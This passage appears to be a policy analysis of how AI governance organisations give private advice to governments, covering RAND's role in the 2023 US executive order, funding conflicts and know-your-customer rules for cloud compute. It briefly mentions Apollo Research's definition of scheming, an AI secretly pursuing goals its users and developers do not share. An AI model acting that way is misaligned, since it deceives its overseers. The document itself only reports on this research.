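The 2025 report replaces the heading with a list of eight "Other Outputs", including essays on GovAI's website, magazine articles and a paper on how the Department of Labor's new research hub could study AI's effects on jobs. All eight are public, but none is presented as an answer to a request for information. The report doesn't make clear whether GovAI stopped answering such requests or only stopped listing its answers.

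| Channel | What GovAI makes public | What remains private |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to US requests for information (2024) | Authors and full text | Any later conversations with the agency |
| Drafting the EU code of practice | The vice-chair's name and role | Which wording came from him |
| Opinions on the scope of the AI Act | The general subject and the body that received them | Authors and text |
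| Secondments | Host organisations | Most names, the tasks and the advice |
| Feedback to AI companies | That GovAI gave it | The companies, the text and any changes they made |
| Closed events | Date, subject and hosts | Who said what, and usually who came |

GovAI discloses more about some of its closed events than others. It reports that 10 to 15 experts met under the Chatham House Rule at a September 2025 roundtable with the British Foreign Policy Group, a think tank, to discuss Britain's place in international AI policy, including whether the country could mediate between the United States and China. A summary like this shows that a conversation took place and what it was about, but not which proposals the experts rejected, which would often be the most useful part for someone working on the same question.

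Neither annual report lists a memo to a compute provider, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since the lists would leave out a confidential memo. GovAI researchers have published work on how governments could regulate the cloud, and GovAI discussed the subject at a roundtable with Chatham House, a London institute, in May 2024. Some of the AI companies that received feedback on their safety frameworks may also rent out computing power. However, these frameworks mainly concern the companies' own AI models, so feedback on them is different from advice about checking or monitoring cloud customers.

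### How other groups describe their private advice

Apollo Research, an AI safety group, says little about its clients on its technical governance web page but more in *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts*. There it says it has developed "privately held demonstrations" and special briefing materials, and has given written and oral advice on request. The subjects include scheming, its term for an AI system secretly pursuing goals that its users and developers do not share. Apollo names many of the bodies it has met, including the EU AI Office, AI safety institutes in several countries, agencies within the US intelligence community and the staff of three congressional committees. It lists more recipients than GovAI does, but doesn't say which of them received which advice.

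Apollo Research has also published advice after giving it privately. In October 2023 it released *Recommendations for the next stages of the Frontier AI Taskforce*, which contains two recommendations it had recently shared with the Taskforce, the UK government team that later became the AI Security Institute. One concerned the Taskforce's possible future as a regulator, and the other was that it focus on national security and systemic risks. Publishing advice shortly after sharing it privately lets officials read it first and critics respond soon afterwards. This works less well for a demonstration that would help someone misuse an AI system, or for advice that reveals an unannounced policy.

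Apollo no longer fits the usual description of independent research organisations as non-profits. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit, and setting up a team to build AI safety products. An official who hears from Apollo that companies should monitor their AI agents more closely now has to consider that Apollo sells a monitoring product. The recommendation may still be right, and Apollo's researchers may know more about the problem because they build tools for it.

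IAPS, by contrast, says that it accepts no funding from for-profit organisations and relies on philanthropic organisations and individual donors. It has offered private advice from the start. The launch notice, Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, promised quick briefings in response to "decision-makers' immediate needs" alongside longer research. A funding rule like this removes one source of bias but does not settle when a briefing should become public.

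Epoch AI's stated policy is to give priority to projects with public outputs, but it makes exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics, and then tries to find "acceptable compromises". It also publishes a list of clients, which includes the UK technology department, for consultations in 2024 and 2025, and the EU AI Office, for technical consultations in 2026. For simplicity, the list may omit engagements worth less than $30,000.

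The threshold is sensible for a research contract but less so for advice. A two-page memo might cost a few thousand dollars and still affect an important decision, so price is a poor guide to whether the public should know about it. Free advice would never reach the threshold. Even so, Epoch AI's list lets an outsider ask the UK department about a specific piece of work, which most descriptions of private advice don't allow.

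### Testing claims of influence

Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, wrote in the 2024 report that many different initiatives had drawn on its researchers' work and expertise. His examples were the first authoritative international report on AI risks, the EU code of practice and AI companies' safety frameworks. Garfinkel and his colleague Sam Manning were certainly involved in the first, as writers of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Anderljung's post makes a contribution to the code very likely. For the safety frameworks, GovAI doesn't name any company or describe any change, so its own statement is the only evidence that companies used the feedback.

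To show that advice changed a decision, an organisation would need evidence that the decision would otherwise have been different. A record of the advice helps, and a decision that matches the advice helps more, but the officials may have favoured the proposal before anyone suggested it.

IAPS makes stronger claims than GovAI and gives readers more to check. IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) says the organisation contributed to the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, and that the plan reflects its recommendations on research priorities and on verifying the location of AI chips. It also says that two congressional bills, the Chip Security Act and Stop Stealing Our Chips, incorporate its research. The written submission IAPS sent the government before the plan came out, *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), is available on a US government website, so readers can compare it with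 the plan.

A close match would still not prove that the advice shaped the plan. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that favours much tighter limits on AI development, answered the same request on the same day and, according to the list in MIRI's *Research*, also discussed export controls. If both groups found some of their ideas in the final plan, both could truthfully say that it reflected their recommendations, even if officials had taken the ideas from elsewhere. Earlier drafts, or testimony from the officials who wrote the relevant passages, would be much better evidence than the final text.

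Small changes in wording can also enlarge a claim. In an earlier version of its overview, Apollo Research wrote that its research on testing AI systems had informed its input into the EU code and several US bills. The later version says the work has shaped, and is still shaping, "legislative frameworks" in Europe and America. That is a claim about the legislation itself, not just about what Apollo sent to lawmakers. Apollo may have learned in the meantime that its input had an effect, but the page gives no evidence of one.

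GovAI's claims about its training programme have a similar weakness. In its first full survey of former fellows, the average respondent estimated that three months at GovAI had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. Former fellows can probably judge whether the programme helped them find a job, but they have no reliable way to measure their future impact or compare it with what they would have achieved without GovAI. People who did well afterwards may also be more likely to answer a survey.

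Self-reports can also understate influence. A secondee who rewrote an important paragraph of a government document may not be allowed to say so, and a company may accept feedback only if the adviser never mentions it. GovAI called both 2024 and 2025 its most active year so far for policy engagement, which is plausible given its growing staff. But an organisation can count and publish its activity without anyone's permission, while the advice itself may be confidential. Both reports could therefore omit GovAI's most important advice from either year, as well as its worst.

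## RAND and US AI policy: the 2023 executive order and the dispute over evidence

Almost everything the public knows about GovAI's private advice comes from GovAI. The best-known American case has more sources, and they disagree. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long list of instructions about AI. RAND confirms that its researchers helped with the order. Most of the detail comes from an investigation published that December by the political news outlet Politico, which relied partly on unnamed sources. The rest comes from RAND's short statements to reporters and a hostile letter that Republican senator Ted Cruz sent RAND on 13 September 2024.

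The dispute is mainly about section 4 of the order, which covers safety and security. It required the Department of Commerce to make developers of the most powerful AI models report on their training, security and test results, and to make owners of very large computing clusters report those clusters. It also began work on screening purchases of synthetic DNA and checking the foreign customers of cloud companies.

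### What RAND confirmed and what others said

A RAND spokesperson said in 2025 that the institute's researchers "did provide technical expertise and analysis to inform the EO" because policymakers had asked for it, according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*. The spokesperson also said that Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had "no role" in crafting the order. Earlier, when Politico's story came out, another spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, described such work as RAND's ordinary business of doing research and sharing it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023).

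Cruz's letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, gives a fuller account based on Politico's reporting. According to that account, Matheny acknowledged a few days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. The account also says that RAND's "senior information scientist" and some colleagues supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Jeff Alstott gave that job title when he testified to the Senate in September 2023. Cruz also complained that a RAND spokesperson had played down the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

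These statements are compatible, because an institute can help with an order without its president taking part, and it can provide technical expertise as draft text. But RAND's wording is vague enough to cover anything from a short note about computer chips to a complete draft of section 4.

A more serious disagreement is about whose ideas the provisions were. Liberty Nation, a commentary site, quotes an unnamed AI researcher who told Politico that RAND had acted as the "initial recommender for key provisions" when it should have been helping the administration carry out its own priorities. The researcher called this an "influence operation". RAND replies that officials asked for the help. Again, both may be right, because officials can ask for help and still leave most of the choices to the adviser. They do this if they ask what the government should do about powerful AI models, but if they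 ask for a suitable reporting threshold, they have already made most of the choices themselves. The original requests would therefore be at least as informative as RAND's drafts.

Some later accounts gave RAND a larger role. DailyAI wrote that RAND's consulting had included "drafting the final documents", and The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described the order as "heavily shaped" by RAND. Both articles retold Politico's story, so neither independently confirms it.

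| Claim | Who made it | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|---|
| RAND researchers contributed expertise to the order | RAND | Confirmed by the adviser |
| Policymakers asked for it | RAND | Self-report |
| RAND supplied substantial drafts, especially for section 4 | Politico, as Cruz summarises it | News report |
| RAND originated key provisions | An unnamed researcher, to Politico | Allegation |
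| The order adopted all six of Alstott's public recommendations | Cruz | An inference that anyone can check |
| RAND's ties to AI companies help explain its work on the order | Cruz | An inference about motive |

Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone there who had worked on the order or advised federal officials about it. He also asked which RAND staff had been paid by another organisation. The Benton Institute's summary, *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), also mentions a request for a list of meetings. Full answers would have revealed who gave the advice and perhaps some of its content. RAND had until 27 September to respond, but it does not appear to have published a reply. Cruz was then the senior member of the minority party on the committee, so he could ask for documents but not subpoena them. Members of the public have even less power, because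 records law does not give them access to many White House papers.

The letter is unreliable beyond the facts it documents. Cruz wrote it less than eight weeks before a presidential election and presented the order as a plan to censor speech. As support, he cited contracts under which the Department of Homeland Security paid RAND for research on misinformation in 2021 and 2022. The contracts are not evidence of censorship, and Cruz gave no evidence linking the research to the drafting of section 4.

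### Comparing the public testimony with the order

One of Cruz's claims can be checked without private papers. On 19 September 2023, 41 days before Biden signed the order, Alstott made six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee. The written version is in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) and can be compared with the text of the order (Federal Register, 2023). If the two match closely, RAND may have done little more in its private drafting than repeat advice it had already given in public.

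Two of the recommendations use a threshold of 10^26 operations, meaning the total calculations performed to train a model. Alstott said this was several times more than any existing AI system had needed.

| Alstott's recommendation | Closest provision in section 4 | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners report large computing clusters, for example those with over 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check who runs very large computations on them | Owners report each cluster's existence, location and computing power. Customer checks cover foreign customers only | Close on reporting, partial on customers, and no duty to secure the cluster |
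| Make developers of models above 10^26 operations protect them from theft and leaks | Developers above 10^26 operations report what protections they have | Same number, weaker duty |
| Require independent assessment of these models before, during and after training, with the option of holding back unsafe ones | Developers report the results of their red-team tests, which are deliberate attempts to bring out dangerous behaviour | Much weaker. There is no independent assessor and no power to delay a release |
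| Create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems | None | No match |
| Make sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that produce it verify their customers | A screening framework that includes customer checks. Recipients of federal research funding must buy from firms that follow it | Partial |
| Screen all synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework, with no set length | Partial |

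Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" recommendations. Section 4 of the order covers five of the six subjects but adopts no recommendation in full. Where they differ, Alstott mostly asked for requirements to act, while the order imposed requirements to report. This probably reflects the limits of presidential power. The order based its reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a law about securing supplies for national defence, and its cloud rules on emergency economic powers. Neither clearly allowed the president to set up the kind of approval system that Alstott compared to the government's review of rocket launches.

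The 10^26 figure is the best evidence of a common origin, since it was not the only reasonable choice. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 for a similar purpose. But two groups could have reached 10^26 separately, particularly if they were reading the same research, because it is a round number just above the compute used to train the largest existing models.

The order's other numbers don't match Alstott's testimony. Its threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, on machines in one data centre linked by very fast connections. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, could perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number format commonly used for training, so reaching the threshold would take about 100,000 of them, ten times the number in Alstott's example. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological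 sequence data, which the testimony did not mention. Someone settled these details in private, and the published text doesn't show whether it was RAND, officials or another adviser.

The resemblance on synthetic DNA is weak evidence of RAND's influence, because anyone who knew the field could have recommended much the same thing. The US health department had issued a voluntary screening framework in 2010 and updated it in 2023, and most commercial suppliers already screened their orders as members of an industry consortium, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The order told officials to build on existing guidance.

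Section 4 also covers subjects that Alstott's six points did not, including critical infrastructure, the labelling of AI-generated content, models that anyone can download, the release of federal data and a future national security memorandum on AI. If RAND's drafts covered most of section 4, the testimony contains only part of its advice. If they covered only the reporting rules and biosecurity, anyone who read the testimony closely already knew the substance of that advice, though not the wording.

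The testimony may also have followed the private advice. An order of this length takes months to write, and RAND has not said publicly when its help began. Alstott told the senators about his earlier jobs at the White House and in the intelligence community, but his written testimony contains nothing about an order in preparation. Critics could have replied to the six recommendations in the following weeks, but they would have thought they were answering one expert witness among many. They would probably have tried harder if they had known that his institute was helping to write the rules.

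### The conflict-of-interest charge

Cruz argued that RAND had ties to companies that stood to gain from the order. His argument depends on money, the outside positions of two people at RAND, and the assumption that the order favoured established AI companies.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has published details of its funding for RAND. It gets most of its own funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. That October, the month of the order, it gave another $10.5 million. This went to similar work, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. These sums make up the $16 million in Cruz's letter.

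Cruz left out a separate $14 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for biosecurity work, the subject of two of Alstott's six recommendations. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists three more grants to RAND after the executive order: $2.5 million in April 2024 (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*), $6 million in August 2024 for the centre Alstott directed (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*) and $2.5 million in May 2025 (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*). These six gifts total $41 million.

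Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend every one of these grants. This gave the donor less control over particular studies than a grant for a named project would have, but it also made the funding depend heavily on the donor's confidence in one person. Open Philanthropy said Matheny's earlier work had impressed it. RAND also runs four research centres for the federal government, so it could survive without Open Philanthropy, but that might have been much harder for its newer AI programmes.

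Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. It is a separate organisation, though it did have a financial link to Anthropic, because Moskovitz had been a major investor in the company's first funding round in 2021. A donor can sincerely support regulating AI while owning part of a company that regulation would affect.

Matheny had a more direct tie. In September 2024, Cruz wrote that Matheny "is" one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Cruz cited an Anthropic announcement dated 19 September 2023, but Matheny had left the trust that December. He was still a trustee in October 2023, when RAND was helping with the order, which is the period relevant to the charge. Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Cruz did not show that either worked on the order, and RAND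 denies that Matheny did.

The claim that the order protected established companies is the weakest part of the argument. By Alstott's estimate, no existing model had reached 10^26 operations, so the general reporting rule would first apply to the companies with the most computing power and would not affect small competitors. Cruz could reply that large companies handle paperwork more easily, and that reporting rules tend to lead to licensing, which can keep newcomers out. That is a reasonable concern about later rules, but this order did not require licences.

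Cruz accused RAND of caring too much about misinformation, a present-day problem. Other critics, DailyAI reported, were concerned that RAND's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, would draw its attention towards distant catastrophes and away from racial bias and copyright. Both sets of critics may be right that RAND is biased, but because they disagree about the direction, an official could not correct for the bias by listening to them.

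In 2025, the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt said that a small circle of donors had spent more than $1 billion on efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI, and that Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor. A spokesperson defended Open Philanthropy's record, telling Fortune (2025) that the organisation believed technology and scientific progress had greatly improved human well-being and that AI had "enormous potential". This answers the accusation that it opposes technology, but doesn't address whether one donor should pay for so much of the expertise that governments use.

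In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) describes senior Trump officials attacking effective altruism by name in September 2026 to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. Such attacks make it harder to ask an ordinary question about an adviser's funding without appearing to take a side.

### Paying for staff in Washington

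A donor's money can also reach policymakers through staff salaries. In October 2023, two months before its story about RAND, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) reports in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that the three senators working most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation each had one of these fellows. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

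Lazzaro's description of this influence as covert is only partly fair, since the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a placement programme that Open Philanthropy supports, has a public web page about its fellows. Outsiders could find out that the fellows existed, and often who they were, but not what they told the people they worked for. The same is true of the secondments that GovAI reports. Fellows also worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Both committees later became sources of criticism, the Senate committee through Cruz, although nothing suggests that the fellows were involved.

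Matheny, who sat on Horizon's board when Cruz wrote, had recommended this kind of career years before. In a 2017 speech to an effective altruism audience, quoted by Fox News, he said that government jobs offered "a lot of low-hanging fruit" and that even fairly junior staff could have great influence. He also recommended working for contractors and think tanks. An unnamed former Defense Department official told Fox News that Matheny had since been "very deliberate" about placing people who shared his fears about AI. RAND's spokesperson answered that Matheny wants a wide range of views and is interested in encouraging talented young people to enter public service. The speech is good evidence that Matheny had a strategy, though hardly a secret one. That he carried it out is the official's allegation, and the official gave Fox News no names.

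In July 2024, before writing to RAND, Cruz asked four agencies for information about staff hired to carry out the order under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, non-profits and other outside bodies. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (2024), he objected that agencies did not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, and could therefore get free staff while avoiding oversight. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) noted that government watchdogs had praised the programme. A scheme may be a good way to find scarce experts and still need a central list of who they are.

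Records about one of these appointments, that of Benjamin Buchanan, came out in April 2026 after the Washington Examiner obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. Buchanan had directed a programme on AI and cybersecurity at CSET. Matheny, CSET's founding director, worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought Buchanan in to help with AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding.

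According to the records, Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. The public therefore bore the cost, unlike in the arrangement that worried Cruz, where an outside organisation pays for an official's work and the government gets it free. A conflict of interest was still possible, because Buchanan was on leave from the university and could expect to return to an institution with the same major donor.

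Buchanan told the newspaper that he had carefully followed legal and ethics requirements, and that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House officials. He pointed out that Congress had passed the law to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. He also said he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. If so, he would probably have supported restrictions on chip exports regardless of who funded CSET.

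The Washington Examiner similarly conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a shared funder does not show that anyone gave Buchanan orders. Even so, donors who choose which experts to support can change the mix of people available to a government without influencing any one of them. A White House looking for AI specialists in 2021 would have found many at CSET, partly because Open Philanthropy had paid for the centre to exist. Records of a single appointment aren't enough to measure this effect, which would also require knowing who else was qualified and who was never considered.

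The newspaper also appears to conflate two export rules, which weakens its link between Buchanan and Anthropic's interests. Buchanan's reputation as an architect of the chip restrictions comes from the October 2022 controls, which limited sales of advanced chips to China. The Trump administration rescinded a different rule in 2025, the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued that January and which would have set licensing conditions for chip sales to most of the world. Anthropic's lobbying in 2025 is not evidence of why officials adopted the 2022 controls. Matheny had left the White House before those controls came out.

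### The House letter and the quality of the evidence

On 14 December 2023, the day before Politico published its story about RAND, six members of the House of Representatives from both parties wrote to the head of NIST, the US standards agency, questioning the quality of the research behind AI safety policy. They included Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat. NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute, which would pay outside groups for research.

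The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023) quotes the letter. The members wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism from subject experts, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and basic definitions. They warned that good tests of trustworthiness might take years to develop, and asked NIST to hold AI safety researchers to the same scientific standards as anyone else with federal funding. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* reports that they wanted NIST to avoid research that used invalid evaluation methods or that companies kept secret. They also asked for a briefing on how the institute would award its money.

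This criticism is harder to dismiss than Cruz's because the signatories came from both parties and supported NIST's work on AI. It applies especially to confidential advice. If researchers mostly cite one another, a private memo summarising their findings gives an official the impression of wide agreement, and outside experts can't object because they never see it. But new fields usually begin with a small group of people reading each other's work, and an official who has to act within months can't wait years for better tests, which weakens the letter's case.

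DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) took the letter as a warning about groups like RAND. The letter's text does not name RAND, though it cites RAND's preliminary study of AI and biological weapons. RAND's standing defence of its work, given in a note to Alstott's testimony, is that its publications go through "a robust and exacting quality-assurance process" and that it discloses who funded them. RAND adds in the note that testimony is not a research publication. It made no such promise about draft text for the White House, which outside reviewers would not normally see.

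The cited study illustrates what a few months of further work can change. In the preliminary report of October 2023, RAND researchers described exercises in which people playing attackers consulted AI chatbots. The chatbots did not produce explicit instructions for making a biological weapon, but some of their answers might have helped someone plan an attack. The researchers left open whether those answers added anything to what was already available online.

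RAND published the completed study in January 2024. About a dozen small teams played hostile groups planning biological attacks. Some teams could use an AI model and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Experts judged how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two sets. With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested the models of 2023, which were far less capable than today's, so its result is no guide to current risk.

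The later result bears on what RAND had been telling policymakers. In September 2023, Alstott testified that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics". The result does not strictly contradict this, since a chatbot can assist someone without being more useful than a search engine. But a senator would surely have taken the testimony to mean that AI had made such attacks easier, and RAND's own experiment did not find that it had. Because Alstott made the claim in public, anyone can now compare it with the result. If RAND made the same claim in its private advice on the order, outsiders cannot check whether it included the uncertainty expressed in the preliminary report, or whether RAND sent the White House a correction.

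Officials could write section 4 of the order without accepting the claim in full. Alongside the reporting rules, the section ordered the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how far AI could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also told the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body. Asking for more evidence was a sensible response to a serious but unproven risk, and part of that evidence would come from a body with a formal system of outside review.

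### Revocation

By April 2024 the White House said that agencies had completed more than 100 actions connected with the order. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in Trump's own AI security order of June 2026 resemble tasks in the one he revoked. The new order asks companies to let the government examine powerful models before release, but this is voluntary, and the process for deciding which models qualify is classified.

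## Identity checks for cloud customers: from research proposal to draft US rule

Executive Order 14110, which RAND helped to draft, also dealt with foreign customers of US cloud companies. This part built on a know-your-customer (KYC) policy that was almost three years old. KYC rules require a business to verify and record who its customers are, and banks have long had to follow them to prevent money laundering. Officials, researchers and cloud companies debated extending this duty to cloud computing mostly in public, dated documents, so the public record is much better than it is for RAND's drafts, though it is still hard to tell who influenced whom.

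### A rule against hackers

On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. It directed the Department of Commerce to require US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order concerned hackers who rent American servers, launch attacks from them and move on before investigators arrive, rather than the training of AI models.

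That September, Commerce asked for public comments on the idea. In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration promised to carry out Trump's order. The initiative for doing so, recorded in the Cyber Policy Portal database, committed Commerce to propose a rule and specify which precautions against abuse would qualify a provider for an exemption. Officials had to fight industry pressure to keep know-your-customer (KYC) checks in the strategy, according to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*.

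People concerned about AI were taking up the idea by then. In May 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for similar checks on customers who develop powerful AI. In June a group that included CSET researchers published options for controlling access to chips through the cloud. A bill introduced in Congress in July would have stopped US companies from supporting remote use of export-controlled chips by anyone in China. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), published that October, mentions all three and was the most detailed early proposal for such checks in AI. At the time, Janet Egan worked at the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim at GovAI.

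### A version for AI training

Egan and Heim proposed checking far fewer customers than Trump's order required, but more thoroughly. The duty would apply only to customers using about as much computing as was used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Training GPT-4 cost about $50 million by one estimate, so a customer on that scale could afford to comply. The government would review the threshold regularly. Better algorithms might let developers build a dangerous model with less computing, which would call for a lower threshold, while better defences against misuse might justify a higher one.

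A customer approaching the threshold would have to supply proof of incorporation and name its directors and beneficial owners, meaning people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. The provider would check these details against government registers. It would also ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it.

Most customers this large negotiate with a sales team, so the provider would know about them in advance. For the rest, Egan and Heim suggest automatic warnings when usage reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

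The provider would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched an official high-risk profile. Warning signs might include a place on the Entity List (the US register of organisations subject to special export restrictions), unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing than the best existing models had needed. The Commerce Department could then order the provider to pause or end the service. It would also need to fine providers who ignored the rules. US regulators did not enforce reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

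Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers. A cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any moment, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. A ban would also push Chinese companies towards suppliers that the US government cannot monitor. Supporters of a ban could answer that a customer who has already trained a model keeps it after losing access. The proposal therefore depends on providers noticing a worrying customer before the training is finished.

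A customer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its work between several providers, much as bank customers split up cash transactions when US banks had to report those above $10,000. Cloud providers could catch this by comparing records, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. One technical remedy is private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists.

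### The order and the proposed rule

Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose a rule requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department published the proposal on 29 January 2024.

The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* combined the old policy with the new one, citing both Order 13984 and Order 14110 as its basis. It would require US providers to verify the identity of foreign persons with an interest in an account, keep records about them and make their foreign resellers do the same. A separate section covered reports on the training of large AI models.

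Commerce accepted written comments until 29 April 2024. Such comments are normally public, like answers to a request for information. An organisation seeking different wording could still talk to officials privately, but its opponents at least had the full draft and three months to respond to it.

### Four jobs for a cloud company

A provider that has verified a customer's name still doesn't know what the customer is doing. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) set out four roles that compute providers could play in enforcing AI rules, and assessed whether existing technology was good enough for each.

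The first is securing AI models against theft. Large providers already guard their buildings and networks, which is probably enough to stop opportunistic thieves if the customer also takes care. It is almost certainly not enough against hackers working for a government.

Record keeping is the easiest role, because providers already store customer and usage information for billing. After an accident or an attack, investigators could use these records to find out who trained the model responsible.

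Verifying means comparing what a customer has declared with what the provider can observe. For instance, if a developer said it was training several small models, the provider could check whether its usage looked more like training one large model.

Finally, a provider can enforce rules by slowing or suspending a customer's account, as providers already do when customers break their terms of service. Blocking one particular model is much harder, because the provider would have to inspect the customer's code or data to recognise it.

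These roles would give cloud companies a good deal of power over AI developers, some of which are their partners or competitors. Microsoft has worked closely with OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have ties to Anthropic. A provider might delay reporting a developer it had invested in, or suspend a rival too readily. Heim and colleagues acknowledge these relationships and say that companies should not escape the rules by calling their own AI work "internal". Someone would also need to check that providers carry out these roles properly.

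### What a provider can tell without reading the data

Most of the evidence a provider would need comes from information it already collects.

| Information | What the provider can learn | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details and internet addresses | Who the customer is | Often |
| Billing records showing the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours | The most computing the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
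| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | How much computing the customer really used | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and training data | Which model it is and what it learned from | Providers do not normally look |

Training a very large model produces a distinctive pattern of activity. Tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data with one another in regular ways, with little traffic to or from the internet. Using a model to answer questions from the public requires much more internet traffic.

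Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns. In one set of more than 3,000 computing jobs, it distinguished between ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that these jobs were much more uniform than real customers' work, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high. Suppose a provider screens 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs it has to report. Software that is wrong 5% of the time will find nine or ten of them, but also flag about 50 jobs that don't need reporting. The provider would have to question the customers behind those jobs before reporting anyone.

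Heim and colleagues drew part of their evidence for what providers collect from six interviews with cloud companies between October 2023 and February 2024. The paper does not name the companies. Readers can compare the findings with published privacy policies and technical papers, but a public proposal may also rest partly on confidential conversations.

### Estimating the computing behind a model

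A provider can estimate how many operations a customer has performed by multiplying four numbers:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the customer achieves. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Large training runs often reach about 40%.

Take a customer who rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. At 40% utilisation, the total is

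20,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

This is below the reporting threshold of 10^26 in Order 14110. But billing records contain only the first three numbers, so a provider that doesn't know the utilisation can only calculate the maximum, 1.6 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The customer would have crossed it only with utilisation above 64%.

The difference affects when the warnings proposed by Egan and Heim would go off, if they used the same threshold.

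| Share of the 10^26 threshold | Day reached if the provider assumes 100% utilisation | Day reached at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29 | 72 |
| 80% | 46 | 116 |
| 100% | 58 | 145 |

Assuming that a provider's chips are fully used is safer for the regulator, because no large run on those chips is missed, but a customer could be cut off after using only 40% of the permitted amount of computing. Measuring how busy the chips are would solve this, but it would reveal more about the customer's work.

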